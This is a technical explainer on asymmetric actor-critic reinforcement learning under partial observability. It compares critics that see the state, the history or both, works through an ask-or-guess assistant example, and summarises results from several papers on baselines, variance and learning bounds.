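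**A critic that sees only the state is sound when observations and states correspond one to one.** In that case, if the policy acts only on its latest observation, the critic can infer from the state what the policy will do. Pinto and colleagues' tasks came close to this. The camera had an unobstructed view of the workspace, so the image held nearly the same information as the state in a larger form. The states of the two flat tasks also included velocities, which a single image cannot show, but the policy did not need to know the current velocities because its actions set them directly.

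Baisero and Amato call a problem like this a fully observable one "in disguise". They think a state-only critic will probably also help when a task departs only mildly from that condition. So the 2017 results are good evidence that a critic can use the state instead of interpreting images, but they are not evidence about tasks where the policy has to find out something it doesn't know.

### The ask-or-guess example with a state-only critic

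The ask-or-guess example is such a task. The user's goal stays the same throughout the conversation, so a state-only critic has the same input before and after the assistant asks. Suppose that the assistant asks 5% of the time and otherwise guesses, picking A and B equally often. Engineers fit the critic to full, undiscounted returns. A hundred conversations then give it 105 examples on average:

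- 95 from conversations where the assistant guessed at once, with an average return of 0.5;
- 5 from the moment before the assistant asked, with a return of 0.9;
- 5 from the moment after the user answered, with a return of 1, since the cost of asking is already in the past.

The critic's best prediction is the average of these:

$$V = \frac{95 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 1}{105} \approx 0.543$$

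It makes this prediction at both moments. The correct values are 0.52 before the assistant has acted and 1 once it knows the goal.

Asking incurs a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the prediction at 0.543, so its one-step error is −0.1 + 0.543 − 0.543 = −0.10. Guessing ends the conversation with an average reward of 0.5, so its error is 0.5 − 0.543, or about −0.043. Both errors are negative, but the error for asking is lower, so training makes asking rarer even though it earns 0.4 more than guessing.

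The missing credit appears one step later, when the assistant delivers the right thing after hearing the answer. The error at that step is 1 − 0.543 = +0.457. That credit goes to the delivery, which the assistant already gets right every time, rather than to the question that made it possible.

The critic's value is "ill-defined" in the sense that it depends on the training method. Training the same critic by bootstrapping would give 0.52 instead of 0.543. The two methods would agree if the critic's input contained everything relevant to the future.

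Whether the assistant learns to ask depends on how often it asks at first. With one-step errors, asking beats guessing only if the critic predicts more than 0.6, and the fitted prediction rises above 0.6 only when the assistant asks more than 12.5% of the time. An assistant that starts above that rate learns to ask, while one that starts below it asks less and less, because each drop in asking lowers the critic's prediction and discourages asking further.

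### Why gathering information suffers most

An action that only gathers information doesn't change the state, so a critic that sees only the state predicts the same value before and after it. The two predictions cancel in the one-step error, leaving only the penalty for the action, however valuable the information. In the tiger problem, listening would always score −1. When an action does change the state, the error can also reflect progress, because the new state may have a higher predicted value.

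The error enters through bootstrapping, so the same critic does no harm when it is used only as a baseline. With $\lambda = 1$, asking gets 0.9 − 0.543 = +0.357 and guessing gets −0.043, which restores the correct gap of 0.4. At intermediate settings, asking gets −0.1 + 0.457$\lambda$ and guessing still gets −0.043. Training therefore favours asking once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.125, and the usual setting of 0.95 looks safe.

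That safety depends on the conversation being short. Suppose that both a guess and an informed answer take another 100 steps to write, at one token per step, and that engineers refit the critic to these longer conversations. With $\lambda = 0.95$, asking gets about −0.097 and guessing gets almost exactly 0, because less than 1% of the later credit reaches the question. Training starts to favor guessing over asking at about 30 steps.

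*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) states that an unbiased one-step estimate requires a critic that predicts the value of each history perfectly. A critic that sees only the state generally cannot do this, even with unlimited training.

Robotics researchers still use critics of this kind, with bootstrapping. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives its critic the simulator's state but not the camera images, and computes advantages with the $\lambda$ formula. How much bias this causes depends on the task. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated drone to chase another one. A state-only critic did as well as the best alternative in an open arena and only marginally worse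 when a wall could hide the target. But the drone could often see its target, which makes the problem much milder than one where the hidden state is a user's unstated goal.

Engineers can sometimes add the missing information to the state. If the state recorded whether the assistant had already asked, the critic in the ask-or-guess example could predict 0.52 before the question and 1 after it, and asking would get proper credit. Some robotics teams give the critic part of the history. In *Robust Brachiation on a Life-Sized Dual-Arm Robot Using Waypoint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a robot swings from bar to bar, the critic receives the exact positions of the bars and the actor's own observations, including a few recent steps. In a long conversation, the state would have to record everything that affects what the assistant does next, and the simplest way to guarantee that the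 critic has this information is to give it the whole history as well as the state.

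## Critics that see the history and the hidden state together

Baisero and Amato give the critic the policy's history as well as the hidden state. The quantity it learns to predict is the history-and-state value:

$$V(h,s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid h_t = h,\ s_t = s\right]$$

The history-state value is the average return when the policy has history $h$ and the true state is $s$. Unlike the state-only value, it is always well-defined, because the history's length gives the step number and the history itself determines the probability of each action.

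The history-and-state value is also right on average. Take a history $h$ and average $V(h,s)$ over the states that might lie behind it, weighted by the belief:

$$\sum_s b(s)\,V(h,s) = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid h)\,\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h,s] = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h] = V(h)$$

The middle step works like computing a school's average mark from the averages of its classes, weighted by class size. This averaging fails for $V(s)$ because $V(s)$ mixes in returns from other histories. In the example with a good and a bad state, averaging $V(s)$ gave 5/6 for a step certain to earn 1. A critic that also has the history predicts 1 for that step in both states, so the average is 1.

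### The asymmetric policy gradient theorem

The policy gradient multiplies each action's push by the return that followed. Replacing this return with its average, $Q(h,a)$, leaves the expected update unchanged. Let $Q(h,s,a)$ be the same average for a known state $s$. The policy chooses from the history alone, so its choice carries no extra information about the state, and the belief is the same before and after the choice. It follows that

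$$Q(h,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(h,s,a)$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ does not involve $s$, so averaging over states affects only $Q$. Substituting gives the asymmetric policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t Q(h_t,s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

$Q(h,s,a)$ may be far from $Q(h,a)$ in a single episode, but the differences cancel over many episodes, so the policy learns what it would have learned from $Q(h,a)$.

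Practical algorithms use the one-step error, which now becomes

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1},s_{t+1}) - V(h_t,s_t)$$

For a given history, state and action, the first two terms add up to $Q(h,s,a)$ on average, and the last term is a baseline. The update therefore points in the right direction on average for any $\lambda$, if the critic's predictions are exact and its history includes everything the policy uses.

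### The ask-or-guess example with both inputs

Take the same assistant as before, which asks 5% of the time and otherwise guesses A or B equally often. Before it acts, the critic's correct prediction is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.52 for either goal. After the user has answered, it is 1. The one-step errors are:

- asking: −0.1 + 1 − 0.52 = +0.38;
- guessing: 0.5 − 0.52 = −0.02 on average.

The difference, 0.4, is the true advantage of asking over guessing. With the state-only critic, the errors were −0.10 and −0.043, and training made the agent ask less often.

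The length of the answer no longer affects the question's credit either. The prediction rises to 1 as soon as the user replies, so the question gets its credit then, even if the assistant takes another 100 steps to write the answer.

The history alone fixes the problem here. A critic that saw the history but not the goal would also predict 0.52 before the question and 1 after it, because this assistant does equally well with both kinds of user. Knowing the goal would change the first prediction only if the assistant favoured one guess over the other.

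### What a baseline may depend on

The theorem assumes exact predictions, which no trained critic makes. But a critic used only as a baseline can be arbitrarily inaccurate, as long as its inputs satisfy one condition.

Let $b(h,i)$ be a baseline that uses the history and some extra signal $i$. The signal is admissible if it is independent of the current action given the history:

$$\Pr(i,a \mid h) = \Pr(i \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

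The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b(h,i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\right] = \sum_{h,i} \Pr(h,i)\,b(h,i) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

The inner sum equals $\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1 for every $\theta$, so this sum is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Independence allows $b(h,i)$ to come out of the sum over actions.

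Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, applied this proof to a signal from the future. Their agent assigns incoming jobs to one of two servers. A burst of large jobs just after a good decision makes the return poor for reasons unrelated to the decision. They therefore gave the baseline the whole sequence of later arrivals, which the agent could not know when it acted. This is valid because the choice of server does not affect which jobs arrive. Compared with a baseline that used only the queue lengths, this one reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33%.

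So the baseline for a choice may use any information that the choice does not influence, regardless of when that information becomes available. In *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019) state this rule for any computation that includes random choices.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives a football example. Alice plays badly in a game with strangers, but her team wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce all of Alice's mistakes. A baseline that includes Megan's skill would have predicted the win, so Alice's actions would get almost no credit. The baseline may use Megan's skill, even though Alice did not know it beforehand, because nothing Alice did caused it. Mesnard and colleagues also list the full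 state of a simulator at the moment of the action among the signals a baseline may use.

### Why a state-only critic is harmless as a baseline

Because the policy never sees the true state, its action is independent of the state once the history is known. Any function of the state can therefore serve as a baseline without biasing the gradient, including the predictions of a state-only critic, even though they are ill-defined.

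The problem comes from the critic's prediction after the action, which replaces the later rewards in the one-step error. The action helps determine the situation this prediction describes, so the prediction's errors can differ between actions and may not cancel, unlike those of the prediction before the action, which serves as a baseline. This is why the state-only critic ranked asking below guessing only when training relied heavily on bootstrapping.

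If a history-and-state critic is poorly trained, its errors enter through bootstrapping in the same way. The theorem rules out only bias that would remain even after perfect training.

### When the critic sees the outcome

The clearest case of an inadmissible signal is the reward that the current action goes on to earn. If the critic sees it, the baseline equals the return and every advantage is zero. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient, which should be zero, is then the entire policy gradient, so subtracting it leaves nothing. The proof fails at the step that *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) identifies, because a baseline that varies with the action can't be moved outside the sum over actions.

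A partial leak can be worse. Suppose that the critic in the ask-or-guess example receives a log of complaints, and that users complain exactly when the assistant guesses wrong. After a complaint, the critic correctly predicts 0. Without one, the assistant either guessed right, which happens in 47.5% of conversations, or asked, which happens in 5%. The critic's best prediction is then

$$\frac{0.475 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.9}{0.525} \approx 0.99$$

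Asking gets an advantage of 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09. A right guess gets +0.01 and a wrong one gets 0, so guessing averages about +0.005. With the complaint log, the assistant therefore learns to guess when it should ask, even though the critic predicts as well as its inputs allow and the algorithm uses it only as a baseline. With the full reward, the assistant would only have stopped learning, which an engineer would notice.

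Mesnard and colleagues show that such a baseline can sometimes be repaired by multiplying it by $\pi(a \mid h)/\Pr(a \mid h,i)$, the action's probability before the signal is known divided by its probability afterward. This works only if the signal never rules out an action the policy might have taken. A complaint rules out asking, so the repair would not work here.

### Eight navigation tasks

Baisero and Amato tested the theory on eight small navigation tasks that require an agent to gather and remember information. The policy always received the full history, and the critic received the history, the state or both. They tried 45 combinations of training settings for each method on each task, with 20 runs per combination, and compared the methods at their best settings.

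| Task | What the agent has to do | History-only critic | State-only critic | History-and-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | Visit a priest to learn which exit is good | Failed | Failed | Learned |
| Shopping (two sizes) | Look up an item's position, remember it, go there and buy the item | Learned | Learned slowly, ended with a worse policy | Best |
| Car-Flag | Drive to a marker that reveals which end of the track is good | Failed | Learned | Learned |
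| Cleaner | Steer two robots through a maze, seeing only nearby squares | Learned | Unstable, then collapsed | Learned equally well |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes) | Find a beacon, remember its colour, take the exit that matches | Learned | Failed | Learned equally well |

Policies that remembered only the last two or four steps did badly on most of the tasks, which confirms that the tasks need memory.

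Only the history-and-state critic performed at or near the top on every task. But the state-only critic's success on Car-Flag is a reason not to read the theory too strictly. The agent has to gather information in that task, yet the state-only critic was good enough despite its bias. The unbiased history-only critic failed there, because an unbiased target helps only if the network can learn it.

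These experiments also used one-step errors, which rely on the critic as heavily as possible. With a larger $\lambda$, the state-only critic might have done less damage, at least in short episodes.

### Heaven-Hell

Heaven-Hell is the closest of these tasks to the ask-or-guess example. The agent walks through a forked corridor with three dead ends. Heaven is at one, with a reward of 1, hell is at another, with a reward of −1, and a priest is at the third. Heaven's position varies between episodes.

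At each step the agent moves north, south, east or west. It observes only its own position, except at the priest, where it observes heaven's position instead. To do well, it has to walk to the priest, return to the fork, and take the correct exit.

This is hard to learn by trial and error because nothing before the exit earns a reward. An agent that picks an exit without visiting the priest earns 0 on average, and so does one that wanders until the episode ends at step 100. Visiting the priest doesn't help an agent that hasn't yet learned to use what it observes there.

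A state-only critic gives the trip no credit, because the state consists only of the agent's position and heaven's position, and both are the same when the agent returns to the fork. A history-only critic can in principle distinguish an agent that has made the trip from one that has not, but it has to learn from rare successes that one observation, many steps earlier, indicates which exit is rewarded. It did not learn this in Baisero and Amato's runs. Only the history-and-state critic produced agents that learned the task, and it did so in both sizes. Ebi and colleagues later reran the smaller size with the same settings, and this critic again did best.

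Baisero and Amato also recorded what the critics predicted at the fork of the larger version in four situations, with heaven on the left or right and the priest already visited or not. For an agent that guesses until it has visited the priest and then uses what it learned, the correct values are 0 before the visit and a little under 1 after it.

The state-only critic necessarily gave the same prediction before and after the agent visited the priest. The history-only critic couldn't distinguish left from right before the visit. The history-and-state critic could distinguish all four situations, and it predicted a higher return after the visit. That increase gives credit to the steps leading to the priest.

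How much this explains is less clear, because a critic should predict a high return after the visit only once the policy has begun to use the information. Baisero and Amato note that each critic's predictions rose and fell with its agent's performance. The predictions show that this critic could reward the trip, but not whether the critic or the policy improved first.

### Using the policy's own memory

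Histories grow with every step, so critics usually compress them. A recurrent network does this by updating a fixed-size memory after each observation. The policy has one such network, and a standard history-and-state critic must train another from scratch.

Louette and colleagues drop the second network and give the critic the state together with the policy's own memory. They prove that this loses no information about the future return. The memory determines how the policy chooses actions, the state and the chosen action determine what happens next, and the new observation then updates the memory, so nothing else in the history can affect the return. The proof depends on including the state, because two histories can leave the policy with the same memory while the world is in different states.

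In their drone-chasing experiments, with 20 runs per critic, this version did at least as well as the standard history-and-state critic and learned faster. In the arena without a wall, the standard critic levelled off lower and varied much more between runs. It did worse than even the state-only critic, whose bias hardly mattered there. Louette and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the extra network.

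They also tried a critic that received the state, the latest observation and the previous action. It learned nothing useful in either arena, and they take this as evidence that memory is the deciding factor. This is not very convincing, because the state-only critic had even less information and did well. Difficulty learning from the camera images seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Signals short of the full state

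Engineers often have some privileged information but not the full state, such as readings from extra sensors in a building during a trial period. In the informed asymmetric actor-critic, which Ebi and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the critic receives the history and any signal $i$ generated from the current state. Its value is $V(h,i) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h,i]$, and the same proof works with $i$ in place of $s$. The average over signals is again $V(h)$, and the expected policy gradient is unchanged. The full state is the special case $i = s$.

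The result covers useless signals as well as useful ones, so engineers still have to choose. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests.

Before training the policy, a researcher can test whether the privileged signal contains information about the return that the history does not. The researcher collects some episodes, for instance with a policy that acts at random, and fits one model to predict the return from the history and action, and another to predict the signal from the same inputs. If the two models' errors are related, the signal contains such information. To rule out coincidence, the researcher shuffles the return errors between episodes many times and counts how often the shuffled data show an equally strong relation.

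The other test trains two critics, one with the signal and one without, and compares their squared errors on episodes that neither was trained on. The signal passes if adding it reduces the error too consistently to be chance.

They tested both on an artificial problem with 20 states, each described by five numbers. The policy observed the first two, while the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Each figure below is an average over ten runs, and a p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the signal were useless.

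| Numbers the critic receives | p-value before training | p-value from comparing critics | Total return over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (nothing new) | 0.438 | 0.801 | 107,000 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.170 | 0.397 | 108,000 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.068 | 0.009 | 107,000 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 123,000 |
| All five | 0.038 | 0.072 | 119,000 |

An ordinary history-only critic reached 106,000. Both tests favoured the combination with the two relevant numbers and without the irrelevant third, and this combination also gave the highest return. But its lead over the full state is too small to mean much, since individual runs varied by about 18,000. The third row is more informative, because the signal clearly improved the critic's predictions there, yet the policy learned no better than without it.

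Results on the twelve benchmark tasks, with 20 runs each, varied a great deal by task. Six were navigation tasks from Baisero and Amato's set. In Car-Flag, giving the critic only the car's velocity worked better than giving it the full state. In Memory-Four-Rooms, a view of the squares around the agent also beat the full state and added less training time. In the smaller version of that task, training took 6% longer than with a history-only critic, compared with 58% longer for the full state. In Heaven-Hell, the distance to heaven worked nearly as well as the full state.

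The other six tasks came from POPGym, a collection of memory tests. The clearest gain was in balancing a pole on a cart when the policy could observe positions but not speeds. The final score was 0.06 without a privileged signal, 0.57 with the full state, 0.58 with only the pole's turning speed, and 0.17 with only the cart's speed.

On other POPGym tasks, the evidence for partial signals is weak. Ebi and colleagues plot learning curves for only the best of several signals on each task, which makes the method look better than it does in their full results. In Concentration, a game of matching pairs, the full state scored 0.42, the best partial signal 0.26 and no signal 0.24, although the paper's discussion describes the full-state critic as struggling. In Count Recall, where the agent has to say how often a card has appeared, four of the five signals finished below the history-only critic's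 0.85.

In Repeat First, the agent has to remember the suit of the first card and name it at every step. Giving the critic that suit lowered the average final score from 0.83 to 0.35, with large differences between runs, even though the signal is admissible and in theory adds no bias.

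## Why a better-informed critic can speed up learning

Giving the critic privileged information does not change the best policy or the average direction of the updates. Ebi and colleagues note that training has the same objective and the same stationary points (policies where the gradient is zero) with or without it. Yet in the Heaven-Hell task, agents learned only when their critic received both the history and the hidden state. If the objective is the same either way, the extra information can only help by making training faster or more reliable.

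The critic's extra facts might speed up learning by making the learning signal less noisy, saving the critic the work of interpreting a long history, or making up for what the agent's memory fails to record. These competing explanations predict gains on different tasks, so experiments can partly distinguish between them.

### Noise that a privileged baseline removes

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, but they look identical to the policy. The policy succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, and its next action barely affects those odds. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

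A critic given only the history predicts 0.5, and the variance of returns around that prediction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A critic also given the difficulty predicts 0.9 or 0.1, and the variance around either prediction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The difficulty therefore explains (0.25 − 0.09)/0.25 = 64% of the variance. If the update rule subtracts these predictions from actual returns, the noise in the gradient falls by nearly the same proportion. An update from 36 episodes is then about as precise as one from 100 episodes with the history-only critic.

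This is a case of the law of total variance. For a given history $h$ and a privileged signal $i$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}\left[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid h,i)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_{i \mid h}\left[V(h,i)\right]$$

The last term can't be negative, so giving the critic the signal never increases the average remaining variance. The term equals the reduction in variance, and it is zero if the signal makes no difference to the expected return or if the history already reveals the signal. For example, a critic that can recognise a hard maths problem from its wording gains nothing from a difficulty label.

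The load-balancing experiment by Mao and colleagues is good evidence that noise can hold training back, because the two agents differed only in the information their baselines received. The agent whose baseline included the later job arrivals had 50 times lower gradient variance, and only that agent came close to the best rule, which is to send each job to the shorter queue. Baselines of this kind also helped on the other four tasks, including choosing video quality on an unsteady network and walking in simulated gusts of wind.

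The law of total variance describes exact predictions, but a real critic has to learn its predictions, so the gain is not automatic. Mao and colleagues first tried a recurrent network that read the whole sequence of arrivals, and it barely improved on the ordinary baseline. They succeeded by replaying the same sequence many times in training, so that a baseline could adapt to it from a few episodes.

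Ebi and colleagues' artificial problem shows the same gap between theory and training. In theory, the full state explains at least as much of the variance as any part of it. But adding all five state numbers reduced the trained critic's squared error by 0.056, while adding all but the irrelevant third reduced it by 0.064. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that the third number did harm, though Ebi and colleagues suspect that irrelevant inputs can be harmful, especially when they change rapidly.

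In the ask-or-guess example, this explanation predicts almost no benefit. The earlier assistant, which asks half the time and favours A when it guesses, earns an average of 0.8 with users who want A and 0.6 with the others. The variance of its returns is 0.165, of which the user's goal accounts for only 0.01, or 6%. If it guessed A and B equally often, the goal would account for none of the variance. The return from a guess depends on whether the guess matches the goal, and a baseline cannot depend on the guess.

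### Noise that a privileged value adds

Lyu and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict all this. They considered a critic that estimates the value of each action, with the estimate taking the place of the return in the policy gradient. If both critics are exact, using $Q(h,s,a)$ makes the gradient at least as noisy as using $Q(h,a)$. For a policy with one adjustable number, the extra variance is

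$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{s \mid h}\left[Q(h,s,a)\right]\,\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\right)^2\right]$$

In one example, a barista serves coffee or tea without knowing which the client prefers. The right drink earns 1 and the wrong one −1. Given only what the barista knows, serving tea has a value of 0. A critic that is given the client's preference values serving tea at 1 for tea drinkers and −1 for coffee drinkers, so its values for the same action in the same situation have a variance of 1.

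The two results are compatible because they start from different learning signals. Actual returns contain noise from the hidden state, and a privileged baseline can remove some of it. An exact history value contains none of that noise, so replacing it with a privileged value can only add noise. The table gives the variance of the learning signal in both examples, assuming that actions make no difference in the difficulty example and that the barista picks drinks at random.

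| Learning signal | Hidden difficulty | Hidden taste |
|---|---|---|
| Return minus $V(h)$ | 0.25 | 1 |
| Return minus $V(h,s)$ | 0.09 | 1 |
| Exact $Q(h,a)$ minus $V(h)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Exact $Q(h,s,a)$ minus $V(h,s)$ | 0 | 1 |

Difficulty changes every action's return by the same amount, so subtracting a privileged baseline cancels it. The client's taste reverses which action is better, so no baseline can cancel its effect, and the noise it adds disappears only when the critic averages over both tastes. A user's unstated goal is usually more like the client's taste than like difficulty.

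This noise matters more when the agent is more uncertain. Baisero and Amato point out that the variance of the history-and-state value shrinks as the agent's belief becomes more certain, and disappears when the history determines the state. The noise should therefore matter less once an agent has learned to gather information. In the ask-or-guess example, it disappears as soon as the user replies.

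Lyu and colleagues found signs that noise from a critic's extra inputs can do damage. In a two-agent version of the tiger problem, agents whose critic received both agents' histories learned to open an agreed door on the first step without listening. Agents whose critics received one history each did better. On most other tasks, the two kinds of critic did about equally well.

In theory, a critic that receives the state as well as the agents' histories gives the noisiest gradient, but in Lyu and colleagues' experiments it often did best. They attribute this to smaller prediction errors. No engineer has the exact history value in the table, and a critic that has to learn it from histories may get it badly wrong.

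### The state as a summary of the history

Baisero and Amato also think the benefit lies in what the critic can learn. The policy gradient requires the history value, so no other value can be more informative for this purpose. They therefore reject the idea that the state helps by supplying information the history lacks. They add that one could replace the true state in $Q(h,s,a)$ with another drawn at random from the belief and get the same average gradient with the same variance.

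They conjecture instead that the state serves as a feature that summarizes the history. A critic that sees only the history has to work out which parts of a long record matter. The belief would summarize this record very well, and the true state is a random draw from the belief. In Heaven-Hell, for example, a critic that sees the state doesn't have to find the priest's answer in the history.

The best support for this view comes from the robot tasks of Pinto and colleagues, where a state-only critic did far better than an image critic. The images already showed nearly everything in the state, so the state could explain little additional variance. Similarly, in the video game StarCraft, Lyu and colleagues found that state-only critics did best in several battles where units could see most of what mattered to them and the history was mostly redundant.

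But the argument about randomly drawn states does not cover baselines. Suppose a critic has learned to predict 0.9 for the easy tasks and 0.1 for the hard tasks in the earlier example. If engineers then give it a randomly drawn difficulty, its prediction is independent of the episode's outcome, and the variance of the return minus the baseline rises to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. If they train it on random draws from the start, it learns to predict 0.5, and the variance is 0.25. The variance falls to 0.09 only when the critic receives the true difficulty, because only the true difficulty affected the outcome.

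The state can be a useful feature and also supply information that reduces noise. Training one critic on true states and another on states drawn from the belief would separate the two effects. If both critics helped equally, the state would be helping only as a feature.

### What the agent's memory leaves out

So far, the critic has had access to the complete history. But when an agent compresses its history into a limited memory, two histories that imply different beliefs about the world can produce the same memory. Lambrechts and colleagues call this aliasing.

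One example is a variant of the tiger problem. An agent stands at one of two labelled doors. The left door leads to a treasure and the right door to a tiger. The agent can swap doors or enter. Once inside, it stays in the dark forever, earning a reward of 1 per step in the treasure room and nothing in the tiger's. It remembers only its latest observation, which is "left", "right" or "dark". That is enough to act perfectly, by swapping doors when it sees "right" and entering when it sees "left".

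A critic that bootstraps can learn the wrong values if it shares the agent's memory. Suppose the policy always enters, episodes start in each of the four places equally often, and the discount factor is 0.9. The treasure room is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the tiger's room 0. The critic can't distinguish the two rooms, so it values "dark" at 5. It then values both doors at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, although the true values are 9 for the left door and 0 for the right.

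At the right-hand door, this critic values entering at 4.5 and swapping at 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so training pushes the agent towards the tiger. The true values are 0 for entering and 8.1 for swapping. A critic that also receives the state can distinguish the dark rooms and gets both values right. A memory-only critic could also learn the correct averages for the two doors from full returns, because here too the error comes from bootstrapping.

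A state-only critic cannot determine what information the agent has. A memory-only critic has the reverse problem, because the memory may not be enough to determine where the agent is. A memory that is good enough for choosing actions may be too poor for predicting returns, so the critic of Louette and colleagues needs the state alongside the policy's memory.

### The finite-time bounds

Lambrechts and colleagues turned this into a comparison of learning guarantees. They took a known bound on the error of an actor-critic algorithm with a memory-only critic, corrected some small mistakes in its proof, and derived a matching bound for a critic that receives the memory and the state. The critic's error, averaged over the situations the policy visits, satisfies

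$$\text{memory only:} \quad \text{error} \le \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$$

$$\text{memory and state:} \quad \text{error} \le \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$$

The aliasing term is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left\|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{km}\,\big\|\hat b_{km} - b_{km}\big\|_{\text{TV}}\;\middle|\; z_0 = \cdot\,\right]\right\|_d$$

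Here $b$ is the belief given the full history, $\hat b$ is the belief given only the memory $z$, and $m$ is the number of real rewards the critic uses before it bootstraps. The inner bars measure the distance between the two beliefs, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For an agent that has just entered the left door, the treasure has probability 1 given its history but only 0.5 given its memory, so the distance is 0.5. The outer bars average this distance over the situations the policy visits.

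A second bound covers the policy. It limits the gap between the best policy found in training and the best one possible with the same memory:

$$(1-\gamma)\min_t \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\right] \le \varepsilon_{\text{nac}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{inf}} + C\left(\varepsilon_{\text{actor}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{grad}} + 2\sqrt{6}\;\bar\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}\right)$$

The last term is the critic's average error bound over training. The table sets out every term, including the four inside the critic's error.

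| Term | Source of the error | Memory-only critic | Memory-and-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_{\text{nac}}$ | Limited number $T$ of policy updates | Shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ | Same |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{inf}}$ | Gap between the two beliefs under the best policy | Present | **Zero** |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{actor}}$ | Limited number $N$ of samples per policy update | Shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$ | Same |
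| $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$ | Advantages that the policy's features cannot reproduce | Present | Present, possibly larger |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{td}}$ | Limited number $K$ of critic updates | Shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$ | Same |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ | Values that the critic's features cannot reproduce | Present | Present |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ | Bootstrapping from situations unlike those sampled | Present | Present |
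| $\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$ | Gap between the two beliefs along the policy's path | Present | **Zero** |

More data doesn't shrink either of the terms that vanish, so under this explanation a memory-only critic could leave the policy permanently worse, not just slower to learn at first.

The bounds rest on the strong assumption that both critics and the policy's preferences among actions are linear, meaning that each is a weighted sum of fixed features. They also assume a fixed rule for updating the memory, whereas a recurrent network learns what to remember. Finally, the proof requires the factor $C$, which measures how much more often the best policy visits any situation than the policies in training do, to stay finite. $C$ multiplies the critic's error, and it could be very large in a task like Heaven-Hell, where an untrained agent rarely visits the priest and then takes the right exit.

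Removing two terms from an upper bound also doesn't prove that training is faster. Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$ may grow when the critic has the state. In the barista example, the privileged advantage of serving tea is 1 or −1 depending on the client, but the policy's features depend only on memory and action, so their best approximation is 0. This makes $\varepsilon_{\text{grad}}$ equal to 1 when the critic has the state and 0 when it doesn't. The critic that removes aliasing therefore also introduces the noise that Lyu and colleagues identified.

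### When the plain algorithm needs too many episodes

Cai and colleagues asked whether privileged information makes learning efficient in a stricter sense, where the number of episodes needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial growth). The plain asymmetric actor-critic algorithm does not meet this standard, even when its critic receives both the history and the state.

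This result follows from counting computations. The plain algorithm does a small, fixed amount of work for each step it samples, so its total computation is roughly proportional to the number of episodes. But under standard assumptions in complexity theory, finding a near-optimal policy in these problems takes more than polynomial computation, even for a planner that knows all the rules. The plain algorithm must therefore need more than polynomially many episodes.

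Their remedy is to do more computation on the same data. The plain algorithm changes the policy only at the histories it happened to sample, using the one state that occurred there. Cai and colleagues update the policy for every possible memory at once, and they average the critic's values over the belief:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\,\exp\left(\eta \sum_s \hat b(s \mid z)\,Q(z,s,a)\right)$$

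The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly each update favours the better actions. Averaging over the belief also removes the barista's noise, because tea then gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 every time.

There are too many complete histories to update each one, so the memory $z$ holds only the last $L$ actions and observations. The method also needs an approximate belief $\hat b$. To learn it, Cai and colleagues explore with policies that see the state, which is allowed in training, and estimate the transition and observation probabilities. Some states are visited too rarely to estimate these probabilities well, so the method redirects the probability of reaching them to other states.

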